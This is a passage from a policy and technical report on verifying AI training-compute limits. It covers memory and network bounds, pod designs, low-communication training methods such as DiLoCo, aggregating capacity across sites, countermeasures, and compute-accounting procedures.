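To judge whether those numbers are large or small, a verifier needs to know how big a model a run at the compute limit would produce. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little data or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues studied in 2022 which division gives the lowest error, and a common summary of their result is 20 tokens per parameter. In the 6 × P × D rule for training compute, setting the number of tokens (D) to 20 times the number of parameters (P) gives:

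compute-optimal parameters = √(training compute / 120)

For 10^25 FLOP, this is about 290 billion parameters, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Sixteen H100s can hold little more than a quarter of a model this size, while the example facility can hold one 17 times this size.

The next table extends the comparison to other limits. Its last column gives the number of H100s that could complete the run in a year at their peak 8-bit throughput.

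| Compute limit (FLOP) | Compute-optimal parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | H100s needed to hold it | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.5 TB | 6 | 2 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.5 TB | 19 | 16 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 4.6 TB | 58 | 160 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 15 TB | 183 | 1,600 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 46 TB | 578 | 16,000 |

Reaching a compute limit ten times higher takes ten times as much speed but only about three times as much memory. For a one-year window, the two requirements are equal at about 21 H100s. Only smaller clusters have time to train a larger model than they can hold, so for larger clusters the memory check adds nothing to the capacity bound. The example facility, for instance, would need 48 years at peak speed to give a 5-trillion-parameter model its optimal amount of training.

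Rajbhandari and colleagues found the same imbalance on much older hardware. They calculated that 1,024 NVIDIA V100s could hold a trillion-parameter model, but estimated that training it would take more than a year.

The comparison assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. If a model uses only a fraction of them, the chips still have to store the rest. Such a model needs more memory for the same number of operations, so a memory limit constrains it more.

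### Why memory doesn't limit total compute

Even where a compute-optimal model doesn't fit in memory, a developer can use just as many operations by training a smaller model on more data. An 80-billion-parameter model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens, or 260 per parameter. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for this run, but they would need ten years at their 8-bit peak, so their speed rules it out within any plausible window. A shortage of new text wouldn't rule it out, because the developer can train on the same data again, although the model learns less from each repetition.

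At the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the memory of sixteen H100s barely constrains training. The compute-optimal model has 91 billion parameters, slightly too many to fit, but a developer could use the same compute to train an 80-billion-parameter model on 26 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

Developers often choose models smaller than the compute-optimal size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, explains that training on moderately more data than is compute-optimal is worthwhile because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for which the 20-token rule would suggest about 560 billion parameters. But when the ratio of data to parameters is far above the optimum, extra data improves a model much less than the same compute would improve a larger one. A shortage of memory can therefore make a forbidden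 run less worthwhile, but it doesn't make the run impossible.

The maximum model size is still useful for checking declarations. If an operator with sixteen declared H100s presented a newly trained model with 400 billion parameters, the model's training state would normally take 6.4 TB, the memory of 80 H100s. Inspectors would have good reason to ask what other memory the operator had used.

### What loosens the limit

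The answer might be innocent, because 16 bytes of accelerator memory per parameter is a convention and developers have several ways around it.

The formula already assumes sharding. In the simplest way of training on many chips, each chip holds a complete copy of the training state, so adding chips doesn't allow a larger model. An H100's 80 gigabytes can then hold the training state for at most 5 billion parameters, however many H100s there are. With sharding, each chip stores only a slice and fetches the rest from the others as needed. Splitting the training state across 64 chips cuts the memory each one needs for it to a sixty-fourth. Sharding requires about 50 per cent more communication, because the chips have to collect the weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and then combine their gradients. If the links between chips can't keep up, the chips wait and the run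 takes longer.

Storing the optimiser state in a smaller format would let the same hardware hold a larger model. If Adam's two averages took one byte each instead of four, memory use would fall from 16 bytes per parameter to 10, and sixteen H100s could hold 128 billion parameters. An optimiser that kept no averages and no 32-bit weights would need only four bytes per parameter, so the same GPUs could hold 320 billion parameters, enough for the compute-optimal model at 10^25 FLOP. But Rajbhandari and colleagues consider optimisers like Adam crucial to the best results and warn that versions with coarser statistics may affect whether training converges. A run that saves memory this way may need more steps to reach the same quality, or may not reach it.

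Recalculating activations instead of storing them reduces GPT-2's activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB and requires a third more computation. This doesn't change the maximum model size, which is calculated without activations, but it lets an operator get closer to that maximum.

Moving data out of the chips' memory is a more serious problem for the verifier. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) explains that sharding works only if the chips' combined memory can hold everything the training run needs. Offloading removes that condition by keeping part of the training state in the server's ordinary memory. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes a later system, ZeRO-Infinity, that also uses solid-state drives. An inventory of AI chips doesn't include ordinary memory or drives. If the sixteen H100s were in two servers with 2 TB of ordinary memory each, the combined memory would be about 5.3 TB,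 enough for 330 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

Offloading is slow because the connection between an AI chip and its server carries far less data per second than the chip's own memory. According to Rajbhandari and colleagues, transfers in earlier systems could take up to half the training time, which doubles the length of a run if the chips do no computing during the transfers. *H2* (2025) compares four types of chip in groups of 256. The type with the highest peak speed had too little memory to avoid offloading, and it processed 99.5 tokens per second per chip. A type with a lower peak speed but 96 GB of memory processed 136.9 without offloading or recalculating anything. Slow communication between chips was partly responsible for this gap of more than a quarter, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of offloading alone.

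To get a strict maximum, a verifier would therefore also have to count ordinary memory and storage, and assume the fewest bytes per parameter that any training method could use. Storage is cheap enough that this maximum would rarely rule anything out. However, none of these methods raises a chip's peak speed, so the capacity bound still holds.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

Memory also affects speed. A chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can use them, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move per second. The roofline model combines this with the peak:

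achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte moved)

A chip's speed rises with the number of operations it performs per byte moved, until it reaches the chip's peak and levels off. NVIDIA rates the memory bandwidth of the H100 SXM at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To reach its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chip has to perform about 295 operations for each byte it moves.

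Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices with n rows each takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, which gives at most n/3 operations per byte. With 4,096 rows, the ratio is about 1,365 and memory bandwidth isn't a constraint. With 300 rows, the ratio is 100 and the chip can reach only a third of its peak.

The same reasoning explains why running a model can be much less efficient than training it. When a chip generates text for a single user, it loads each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, which limits the chip to about 0.3 per cent of its peak computing speed. During training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together and can reuse each weight for all of them.

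A verifier who used this slower speed in place of the peak could clear larger facilities, but the bound would rest on a forecast about the operator's software, as the assumption of 50 per cent utilisation does. The software determines the number of operations per byte. The operator can raise that number by using larger batches or by combining several steps of a calculation so that intermediate results never leave the chip.

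A treaty could instead impose a physical limit on bandwidth. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, would let an international agency restrict chips' FLOP/s or memory bandwidth to distinguish permitted use of finished models from prohibited training. The roofline model suggests that a cap on bandwidth alone would suit this purpose poorly, because it would slow text generation first and might barely affect well-organised training, which performs many operations per byte. A cap on FLOP/s would slow training first.

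### Registering clusters by memory

Governments and researchers have mostly defined reportable clusters by speed. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals has categories for total operations, operations in further training, and operations per second, but none for memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their treaty draft that memory matters for training, but consider it less important than speed.

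Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, argues that a speed threshold alone leaves a gap because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s with 80 GB each are about as fast as sixteen H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. A cluster like this could go unregistered under the draft's original rule and still hold a model of about 240 billion parameters. This matters most if several such clusters share a training run, since each can hold a large model without constantly exchanging data with the others.

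The proposed remedy is a second threshold of 1,280 GB, the memory of sixteen H100s. A cluster that exceeded either threshold would have to register. Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered cluster could hold to about 91 billion parameters, which works out to about 14 bytes per parameter, not 16. A developer would then have to overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one among sites, which wastes compute. In Rahman's simulations, a covert run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more, and matching the original model's quality would take about five times as many sites. Each extra site needs equipment and staff, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to discover the operation. Rahman rates the measure's effectiveness as medium against both states and other violators, and doesn't claim that it would make such a run impossible.

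In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the institute announced that it had added the memory threshold to its treaty draft. How much the change matters depends on the chip:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Smallest cluster above the speed threshold | Smallest cluster above the memory threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 51 chips | 17 chips |
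| H100 | 80 GB | 17 chips | 17 chips |
| GH200 | 144 GB | 17 chips | 9 chips |
| GB200 | 192 GB | 8 chips | 7 chips |
| TPU v6e | 32 GB | 18 chips | 41 chips |

The new rule covers many more A100 clusters and some more GH200 clusters, but makes little or no difference for the other three chips. It adds almost no work for inspectors, who can look up a chip's memory once they know its model.

Rahman expects the burden on other users to be low because research workstations and standard servers with 640 GB of memory would be exempt. This is true of a server with eight H100s, but eight chips that each had as much memory as a GB200 would have 1,536 GB in total. As memory per chip grows, a fixed threshold will cover ever smaller clusters, including single servers, unless the parties revise it.

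## Network limits and training across several sites

The capacity bound assumes that every chip in a facility could work on the same training run, which requires the chips to exchange data over the interconnect (the links between chips, servers and sites). Slow links can help a verifier when a facility is too large for its capacity alone to rule out a frontier-scale run, because they may limit each efficient run to a small group of chips. Fast links between buildings make verification harder, because several facilities can then share a run that their separate capacity bounds don't rule out.

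### What chips send one another

Developers combine several ways of dividing a training run among chips. The simplest is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica. In each training step, every replica processes its own share of a batch of data. The replicas then average their gradients so that they all change their weights in the same way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each replica must receive at least 2 × P × (R − 1) / R numbers per step, where P is the number of parameters and R is the number of replicas. With many replicas, this is about two numbers per parameter, however small each replica's share of the batch.

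Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several chips, so the chips have to combine partial results many times in every training step, and the next calculation can't start until they do. According to Epoch AI, developers often keep this traffic inside a single server because links between servers are slower.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. For every token, a group passes its activations to the group that holds the next layers, and gradients travel back the same way. The drawback is that groups wait for work to reach them. If the pipeline has S stages and the developer cuts each batch into m pieces, the share of time that chips spend idle is:

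idle share = (S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the chips are idle 47 per cent of the time if there are eight pieces and 11 per cent if there are 56. Newer schedules can eliminate this idle time by delaying part of the backward pass to fill the gaps. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token can be divided in a fourth way, called expert parallelism, which also sends activations.

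Pipeline parallelism can send far less data than data parallelism. For much of the training of Llama 3.1-405B, each replica used 128 H100s and processed about 131,000 tokens per step. The model's gradients take up 810 GB in a 16-bit format. The model passes 16,384 activations per token between layers, so one pipeline boundary would carry only about 4.3 GB in each direction per step. A network limit that stops data parallelism may therefore be too loose to stop pipeline parallelism.

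### How long one exchange takes

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, its gradients take up 200 GB, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits. Dividing this by the link speed gives the one-way transfer time.

| Link speed | One transfer, one way | Total for 125,000 steps, both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 4 seconds | 12 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 seconds | 46 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 13 years |
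| 1 Mbit/s | 19 days | 13,000 years |

The last column assumes that the developer trains the model on 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal amount, in batches of 16 million tokens. At each step, every replica sends its gradients and receives their average across all replicas. Datacenters do much better than the first row suggests, because chips divide the exchange among many links and can keep computing while the data travels. But ordinary data parallelism is far too slow to be practical over a single 1 Gbit/s connection.

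### How many chips can share a run

Even with excellent links, a developer cannot shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips. More replicas need a larger batch to share, and beyond a certain size a larger batch barely helps. The gradients from a small batch are a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to move the weights. A larger batch reduces the noise, but once the estimate is good, additional data adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula for this:

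progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, a training step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large makes 91 per cent of the maximum, so the developer uses ten times as much computation per step for 1.8 times the progress.

Training therefore has to take many steps in sequence, and each takes some minimum time:

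minimum duration = (training tokens / tokens per batch) × minimum time per batch

Epoch AI used this relation in 2024 to estimate a "latency wall", the size beyond which a run cannot finish in time. In one example, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or about 233 million batches of 60 million tokens. Finishing in nine months leaves a tenth of a second per batch. Signals and calculations need at least 120 microseconds per layer, so a batch could pass through about 850 layers in that time. A larger model would have more layers and need more batches, so it would miss the deadline. The run in this example uses about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. After allowing for slower links between servers and for larger batches, Epoch AI put the wall between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

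Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reached a similar figure for three-month runs, about 10^31 FLOP. They expected chips to start losing much of their time to data movement in runs of around 10^28 FLOP.

Both estimates are based on the hardware and methods of 2024. They assume servers with eight tightly linked chips, whereas Nvidia's GB200 systems link 72, and replicas that exchange gradients at every step. Linking more chips or exchanging gradients less often would raise the training size at which the network becomes the constraint. That size is already too large to help a verifier, since even 10^28 FLOP is ten times the highest cap anyone has proposed.

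### Pods with slow outside links

An agreement could deliberately slow the links within a datacenter, since latency there won't stop a forbidden run on its own. Scher and Thiergart propose arranging chips in pods. In their example, 128 chips have links of over 400 Gbit/s to one another but share a connection of only 1 Mbit/s to everything outside the pod.

Preventing pods of chips from working together could extend the capacity argument to much larger datacenters. A pod of 128 H100s running at their 8-bit peak can perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the pods cannot work together, no single training run can pass that threshold within a year, even in a datacenter with a hundred pods. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, one 128-chip pod could reach it in 46 days, so the agreement would need to restrict pods to at most 16 chips.

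Inference, the running of a finished model, can continue under a network limit because text takes up little space. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, enough to identify any entry in a vocabulary of 128,000. They estimate that a pod running Llama 3.1-405B could read about 40,000 tokens a second, which requires 85 kilobytes per second. In training, the same pod completed a step every 6.2 seconds, so it would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second, about 1.5 million times the inference rate, and receive as much.

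They then assumed that better training methods could cut the exchange 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. Their limit of 1 Mbit/s (125 kilobytes per second) would still make such a run roughly a hundred times slower, while leaving enough bandwidth for the text.

Scher and Thiergart also considered pipeline parallelism across 128 pods. For a model designed to send unusually few activations, the connection would carry about 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the activations a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, which is still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1-405B. A looser limit might not prevent this kind of training. Earlier researchers trained a billion-parameter model with pipeline parallelism over 500 Mbit/s links, and standard Ethernet cables usually carry at least 1 Gbit/s, so the limit has to be far below the speed of ordinary slow cables.

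**Installation and inspection.** Operators could retrofit existing datacenters by replacing the fast links between pods with equipment that has a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors would check the cables and the switch position on random visits, and cameras would record both between visits. Inspectors would also monitor the supply of networking equipment, in case someone had made an approved cable faster than it looked. A metal enclosure around each pod could block radio signals from hidden transmitters. None of this requires access to code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and expect the work to take less than two years.

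The fast setting is necessary because loading Llama 3.1-405B into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days. At 400 Gbit/s it takes 16 seconds, so the proposal would permit fast transfers about every 48 hours. At Llama's training pace, a pod could complete almost 28,000 steps between two such transfers. Published training methods lose quality even with far shorter gaps, but a verifier would still want to control what is transferred during the fast periods.

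The slow connection would also block some permitted work. Images, audio and video take up much more space than text, so some pods might have to handle only text, while others worked under closer supervision. Smaller pods also make inference less efficient. About ten chips can hold some of the best models of 2024, but Scher and Thiergart expect significant efficiency gains from using around 128. Because an operator can reverse the whole arrangement quickly, a state could accept it more easily, but could also abandon it more easily.

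A limit like this restricts efficient training under known algorithms, but the chips in a hundred pods can still perform as many operations as before. A badly coordinated training run across all of them could pass a legal limit on total operations even if it produced a poor model. The pods are therefore good evidence that no useful large run took place, but they don't lower the building's capacity bound. This evidence becomes weaker as training methods need less communication.

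### Training with less communication

Engineers developed these methods for ordinary reasons, such as using chips in several places and keeping runs going when hardware fails. The oldest is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure of adjusting weights after each batch. Each replica trains by itself for H steps, and then the replicas average their weights. Exchanging data once every H steps, instead of at every step, cuts total communication by a factor of H.

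DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, replaces the simple average with a second optimiser. It works in four stages:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for H steps, usually with a standard optimiser such as AdamW.
2. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
3. The groups average these differences and treat the result as if it were a gradient.
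4. An outer optimiser uses that "outer gradient" to update the shared weights, and all groups continue from there.

The outer optimiser uses momentum, so each update keeps part of the direction of earlier ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that this gives much better models than plain averaging.

With H = 100, the 27-minute transfer in the example above happens once every hundred steps, an average of 16 seconds per step. But the groups still send everything at once, so they need a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, and the groups keep training while a fragment is in transit. This lowers the peak demand on the link as well as the total, but every group still has to wait for the slowest.

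Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. Each group trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer waits only for a minimum number of groups, plus a short grace period if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that drops out can rejoin later. In the main experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each was exchanged every 24 steps, so one fragment was sent at every step.

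### How much efficiency is lost

In the first DiLoCo experiments, a 150-million-parameter model trained with 500 steps between exchanges performed about as well as one trained with ordinary data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart cite a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, in which DiLoCo performed slightly worse than data parallelism at 125 steps and worse still at 500.

Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss of performance in larger models. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, using eight separate groups. It averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and scored 58.8 on image tests, compared with 58.7. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. Results were also comparable for a 9-billion-parameter model, though it was trained on far less data.

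Decoupled DiLoCo is more efficient than ordinary training in some conditions. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, ordinary training spent 58 per cent of the available time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Decoupled DiLoCo, with the chips split into eight groups, spent 88 per cent. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

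Other teams have trained models over the public internet. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines infrequent exchanges with compressed pipeline parallelism for models of up to a billion parameters, with a modest loss of quality. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with both data and pipeline parallelism between participants on the internet.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these models, which has 72.7 billion parameters. Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the most for any published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026. Participants compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. Rahman reports that the model matched Llama-2-70B, a Meta model of similar size, with substantially fewer training tokens. Better data or model design may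 explain part of that result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

This run used about half the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1-405B used about 80 times as much computation as this run. Nobody has published a frontier-scale run over ordinary internet connections, and it is uncertain how much computation one would waste. Rahman estimates that infrequent exchanges waste between 2 and 10 per cent of the computation in the runs he modelled. Averaging many replicas usually wastes more, because replicas trained on different data may change the shared weights in conflicting ways. Those estimates draw on experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters.

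For the pod proposal, Scher and Thiergart assumed that compression would reduce communication a hundredfold, based on a fine-tuning experiment, and that less frequent exchanges would reduce it another hundredfold. Covenant-72B has since achieved 146-fold compression in full pre-training. With that compression and their original assumption about frequency, the 1 Mbit/s connection would slow a run about 70-fold instead of 100-fold, which is still a wide margin. But a verifier can't keep lowering the limit as methods improve, because inference needs 85 of the connection's 125 kilobytes per second. Compressing the text would allow a lower limit, and Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is likely possible.

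### Adding up capacity across sites

Large companies don't need low-communication methods to spread a run over several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one datacenter. Epoch AI found that each exchange over an 11,000 km fibre loop linking major American datacenters would add only 110 milliseconds of delay. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges, enough to reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP if delay were the only constraint. Bandwidth matters more, but companies can buy more fibre. With a single 51.2 Tbit/s switch at each site, exchanging the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model in an 8-bit format would take about five seconds.

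Power demand gives companies a reason to split a training run across several sites. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continued, and suggest that companies may distribute runs instead. Rahman cites a 2025 study that sketched a 10-gigawatt network of 23 datacenters. Counting the chips on one campus would miss most of the chips used in a run across such a network.

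To rule out a shared run, the verifier has to add up the capacity bounds of all the sites that could have taken part:

joint capacity bound = sum over sites of (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds present)

If a site has several types of chip, each type has its own term. The time window must be the same for every site. Suppose an operator divides the example facility's 1,000 H100s equally between two buildings. In 90 days, each building could perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. Together they could perform up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier can't rule out that the two buildings shared a training run above the threshold.

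The sum of the sites' bounds is as strict as the bound for a single building. Communication between sites can waste operations but can't add any, so the joint bound holds for every training method, including ones not yet invented. A verifier could lower the bound by assuming that distributed runs are inefficient, but that would rely on another forecast about software. It could also be a legal mistake, since limits on training compute count operations even if they contribute little to the final model.

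Deciding which sites to count together is harder than adding up their capacity. Grouping them by owner can miss a run, because the participants need not have the same owner. The full titles of the Covenant-72B and Agora papers describe their participants as "trustless peers" and their training as "permissionless". Grouping sites by type of chip doesn't work either, because Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google's TPUs. They also let extra groups of chips join for only part of a run, which cut the training time by up to 38 per cent. The verifier must therefore include chips that took part briefly, counting them for the time they were available.

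If the verifier can't show that any sites were separate, it has to add up the capacity of all of them, which sharply reduces how much hardware an agreement can exempt. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP over one year, the earlier maximum of 160 H100s for a single facility becomes the maximum for all unmonitored facilities combined. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the combined maximum is 16,000 H100s. By comparison, ten thousand unmonitored sites with 100 H100s each could perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year.

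That total is a theoretical maximum, and coordinating ten thousand sites would be extremely difficult. But it shows that a per-site threshold is not enough to enforce a limit on a whole run. Rahman reaches the same conclusion from a simulation of distributed training, published in May 2026. In the simulation, sites below a registration threshold could jointly exceed existing and proposed compute limits, at added cost. Rahman considers this general finding robust but the exact costs uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP, where the simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments.

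### Proposed countermeasures

Rahman assesses six ways to prevent or detect such runs. The ratings are one researcher's judgements of how effective each measure would be if governments implemented it.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
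| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

One can doubt bandwidth caps and still favor pods, because inspectors would install pods in declared datacenters, where they can see the cables. A cap aimed at undeclared sites would have to cover the public's internet connections, which Rahman considers politically unacceptable. Monitoring traffic is unpromising because most of it is encrypted and its volume alone is weak evidence of training.

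A chip registry addresses the problem more directly. Distributed training is less efficient, so whoever does it has to obtain more chips for the same result. If most chips report their location, the authorities would notice when a large number stopped reporting. However, many chips now in use lack the necessary firmware, and these older, unregistered chips could still contribute to a run alongside newer ones.

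Another proposal would build the restriction into the hardware, so that each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips that the authorities had approved. This resembles a pod without the special cables, but it too requires chips that don't yet exist.

Whistleblower programs become more effective as an operation grows. A run spread over many sites needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at each one, and any of them could report it. This is also part of the reason for the memory threshold. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. A bill passed by the Senate would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training. Whistleblower programs work less well against states, because a foreign program offers little protection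 to someone inside a secret government project.

Financial investigators could also look for spending on chips, which cost millions or billions of dollars for a large run. Banks already look for customers who split large payments into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules.

Inspections at short notice could then confirm a suspicion. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites from 2011, up to 18 a year. Evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the rest. But training with methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after some of the groups are lost, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

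## Facilities whose capacity exceeds the limit

Capacity alone cannot rule out a forbidden training run at a large datacenter. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at their 8-bit peak, which is 62 times the EU's threshold and six times the one in California's SB 53. The chips may have been used only to answer customers' questions that year, but a verifier has to confirm how they were used. In compute accounting, the verifier subtracts confirmed permitted work from the facility's capacity and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a run above the limit. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

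### How much work the verifier has to confirm

Let B be the capacity bound, L the compute limit, and v the share of capacity that the verifier has confirmed as permitted work. The unexplained capacity is (1 − v) × B. This has to be smaller than L, so:

v > 1 − L / B

For 10,000 H100s over a year and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, L / B is about 0.16, so the verifier can leave about 16 per cent of capacity unexplained and has to confirm the other 84 per cent. If the limit were ten times lower, or the facility ten times larger, the share that could remain unexplained would fall to about 1.6 per cent.

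| Number of H100s | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 84% | None needed | None needed |
| 10,000 | 99.84% | 98.4% | 84% | None needed |
| 100,000 | 99.984% | 99.84% | 98.4% | 84% |

The amount of computing that may remain unexplained is the same for a facility of any size. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it is 1.4 million H100-hours a year, about what 160 H100s produce running continuously. An accounting method with a fixed percentage error therefore works only up to a certain facility size, beyond which its error exceeds this amount.

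Unexplained capacity also adds up across sites, so ten datacenters that each have just under 10^25 FLOP of it could together carry out a training run of almost 10^26 FLOP.

Permitted training can also make the requirement stricter. Suppose an operator has openly trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of unrecorded training would bring that model to the EU's threshold, so the unexplained capacity must stay below 2 × 10^24 FLOP. For 10,000 H100s, the share of capacity that must be explained then rises from 98.4 to 99.7 per cent.

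### Switching chips off

The simplest way to lower a facility's capacity is to cut the power to some of its chips. Nobody has to examine code or data for the hours when a chip has no power. An operator with 10,000 H100s could stay below 10^25 FLOP for a year by running only 160 of them, or all of them for less than six days.

Few operators would accept that much idle hardware, but a partial shutdown also helps. Turning off half the chips lowers the capacity bound to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier then has to confirm 68 per cent of the running capacity instead of 84 per cent. The reduction is much smaller with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, from 98.4 to 96.8 per cent.

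To document the hours without power, inspectors could seal the circuit breaker that feeds a rack and put a meter on the circuit. A reading of zero is much easier to interpret than a low one. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew between 63 watts when cold and 96 watts just after a heavy job, so a reading of 90 watts could come from a chip that is cooling down or from one doing a little work.

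An operator can also switch chips back on quickly, so meters or cameras would have to keep records between visits.

### The accounting step by step

For the chips that stay on, the procedure has five steps:

1. The operator logs every workload, including which chips ran it, when, and with what code and data. Idle time needs entries too, so that the log adds up to the facility's total chip-hours.
2. The verifier picks entries at random and checks that the work took place as described.
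3. The verifier converts the operations in the confirmed work into the chip-hours that this work should have taken.
4. The verifier subtracts those chip-hours, and any confirmed hours without power, from the total.
5. The verifier multiplies what is left by the chips' peak speed in their fastest format and compares the result with the limit.

Checking only a sample keeps the second step manageable. If each check covers a randomly chosen chip-hour and always recognises a false entry, the sampling formula for chip inventories also applies to the log. The verifier needs 18 clean checks to show with 95 per cent confidence that false entries take up less than 16 per cent of the chip-hours. Lowering that threshold to 1.6 per cent raises the number to 186, and 0.16 per cent takes about 1,870. These samples are small compared with the 87.6 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide in a year. But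 false entries at these percentages would use up the whole allowance for unexplained capacity, so the rest of the accounting would have to be exact.

Baker and colleagues suggest counting the operations in a declared workload by calculating them from the model, code and data, or by re-running part of the work while software or counters on the chip record them. Total chip-hours are easier to establish, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and the verifier could meter the power unit that feeds each server.

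The third step is the most difficult, because the number of operations in a job does not determine how long the job took. The duration also depends on the chips' utilisation, which, according to Baker and colleagues, can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

The safest conversion assumes that the chips ran the declared work at peak speed, in the least time possible. Kimpson and colleagues use this assumption to limit the hidden work that would fit on a machine:

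hidden operations ≤ (1 − h) × γ × capacity in the declared format

Here h is the declared work as a share of that capacity, and γ is the speed of the fastest format divided by the speed of the declared one. For 16-bit work on an H100, γ is 2. If 10,000 H100s spend a year on declared training at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, h is 0.4. Under the formula, the other 60 per cent of the year counts as free, and in that time the chips could perform 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit. That exceeds a limit of 10^26 FLOP, so the operator would fail the test even if it had declared all its work.

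### Assuming the best achievable utilisation

Baker and colleagues therefore describe a more forgiving conversion, which they call option A. The verifier assumes that the operator ran the declared work as efficiently as anyone could in practice:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable MFU)

MFU is model FLOP utilisation, and the peak is for the declared format. The next table applies this formula to 10,000 H100s doing 16-bit training for a whole year, assuming the verifier puts the best achievable MFU at 50 per cent.

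| MFU the operator achieved | Chip-hours accounted for | Most FLOP the remaining hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 45% | 90% | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 42% | 84% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 80% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 20% | 40% | 3.7 × 10^26 |

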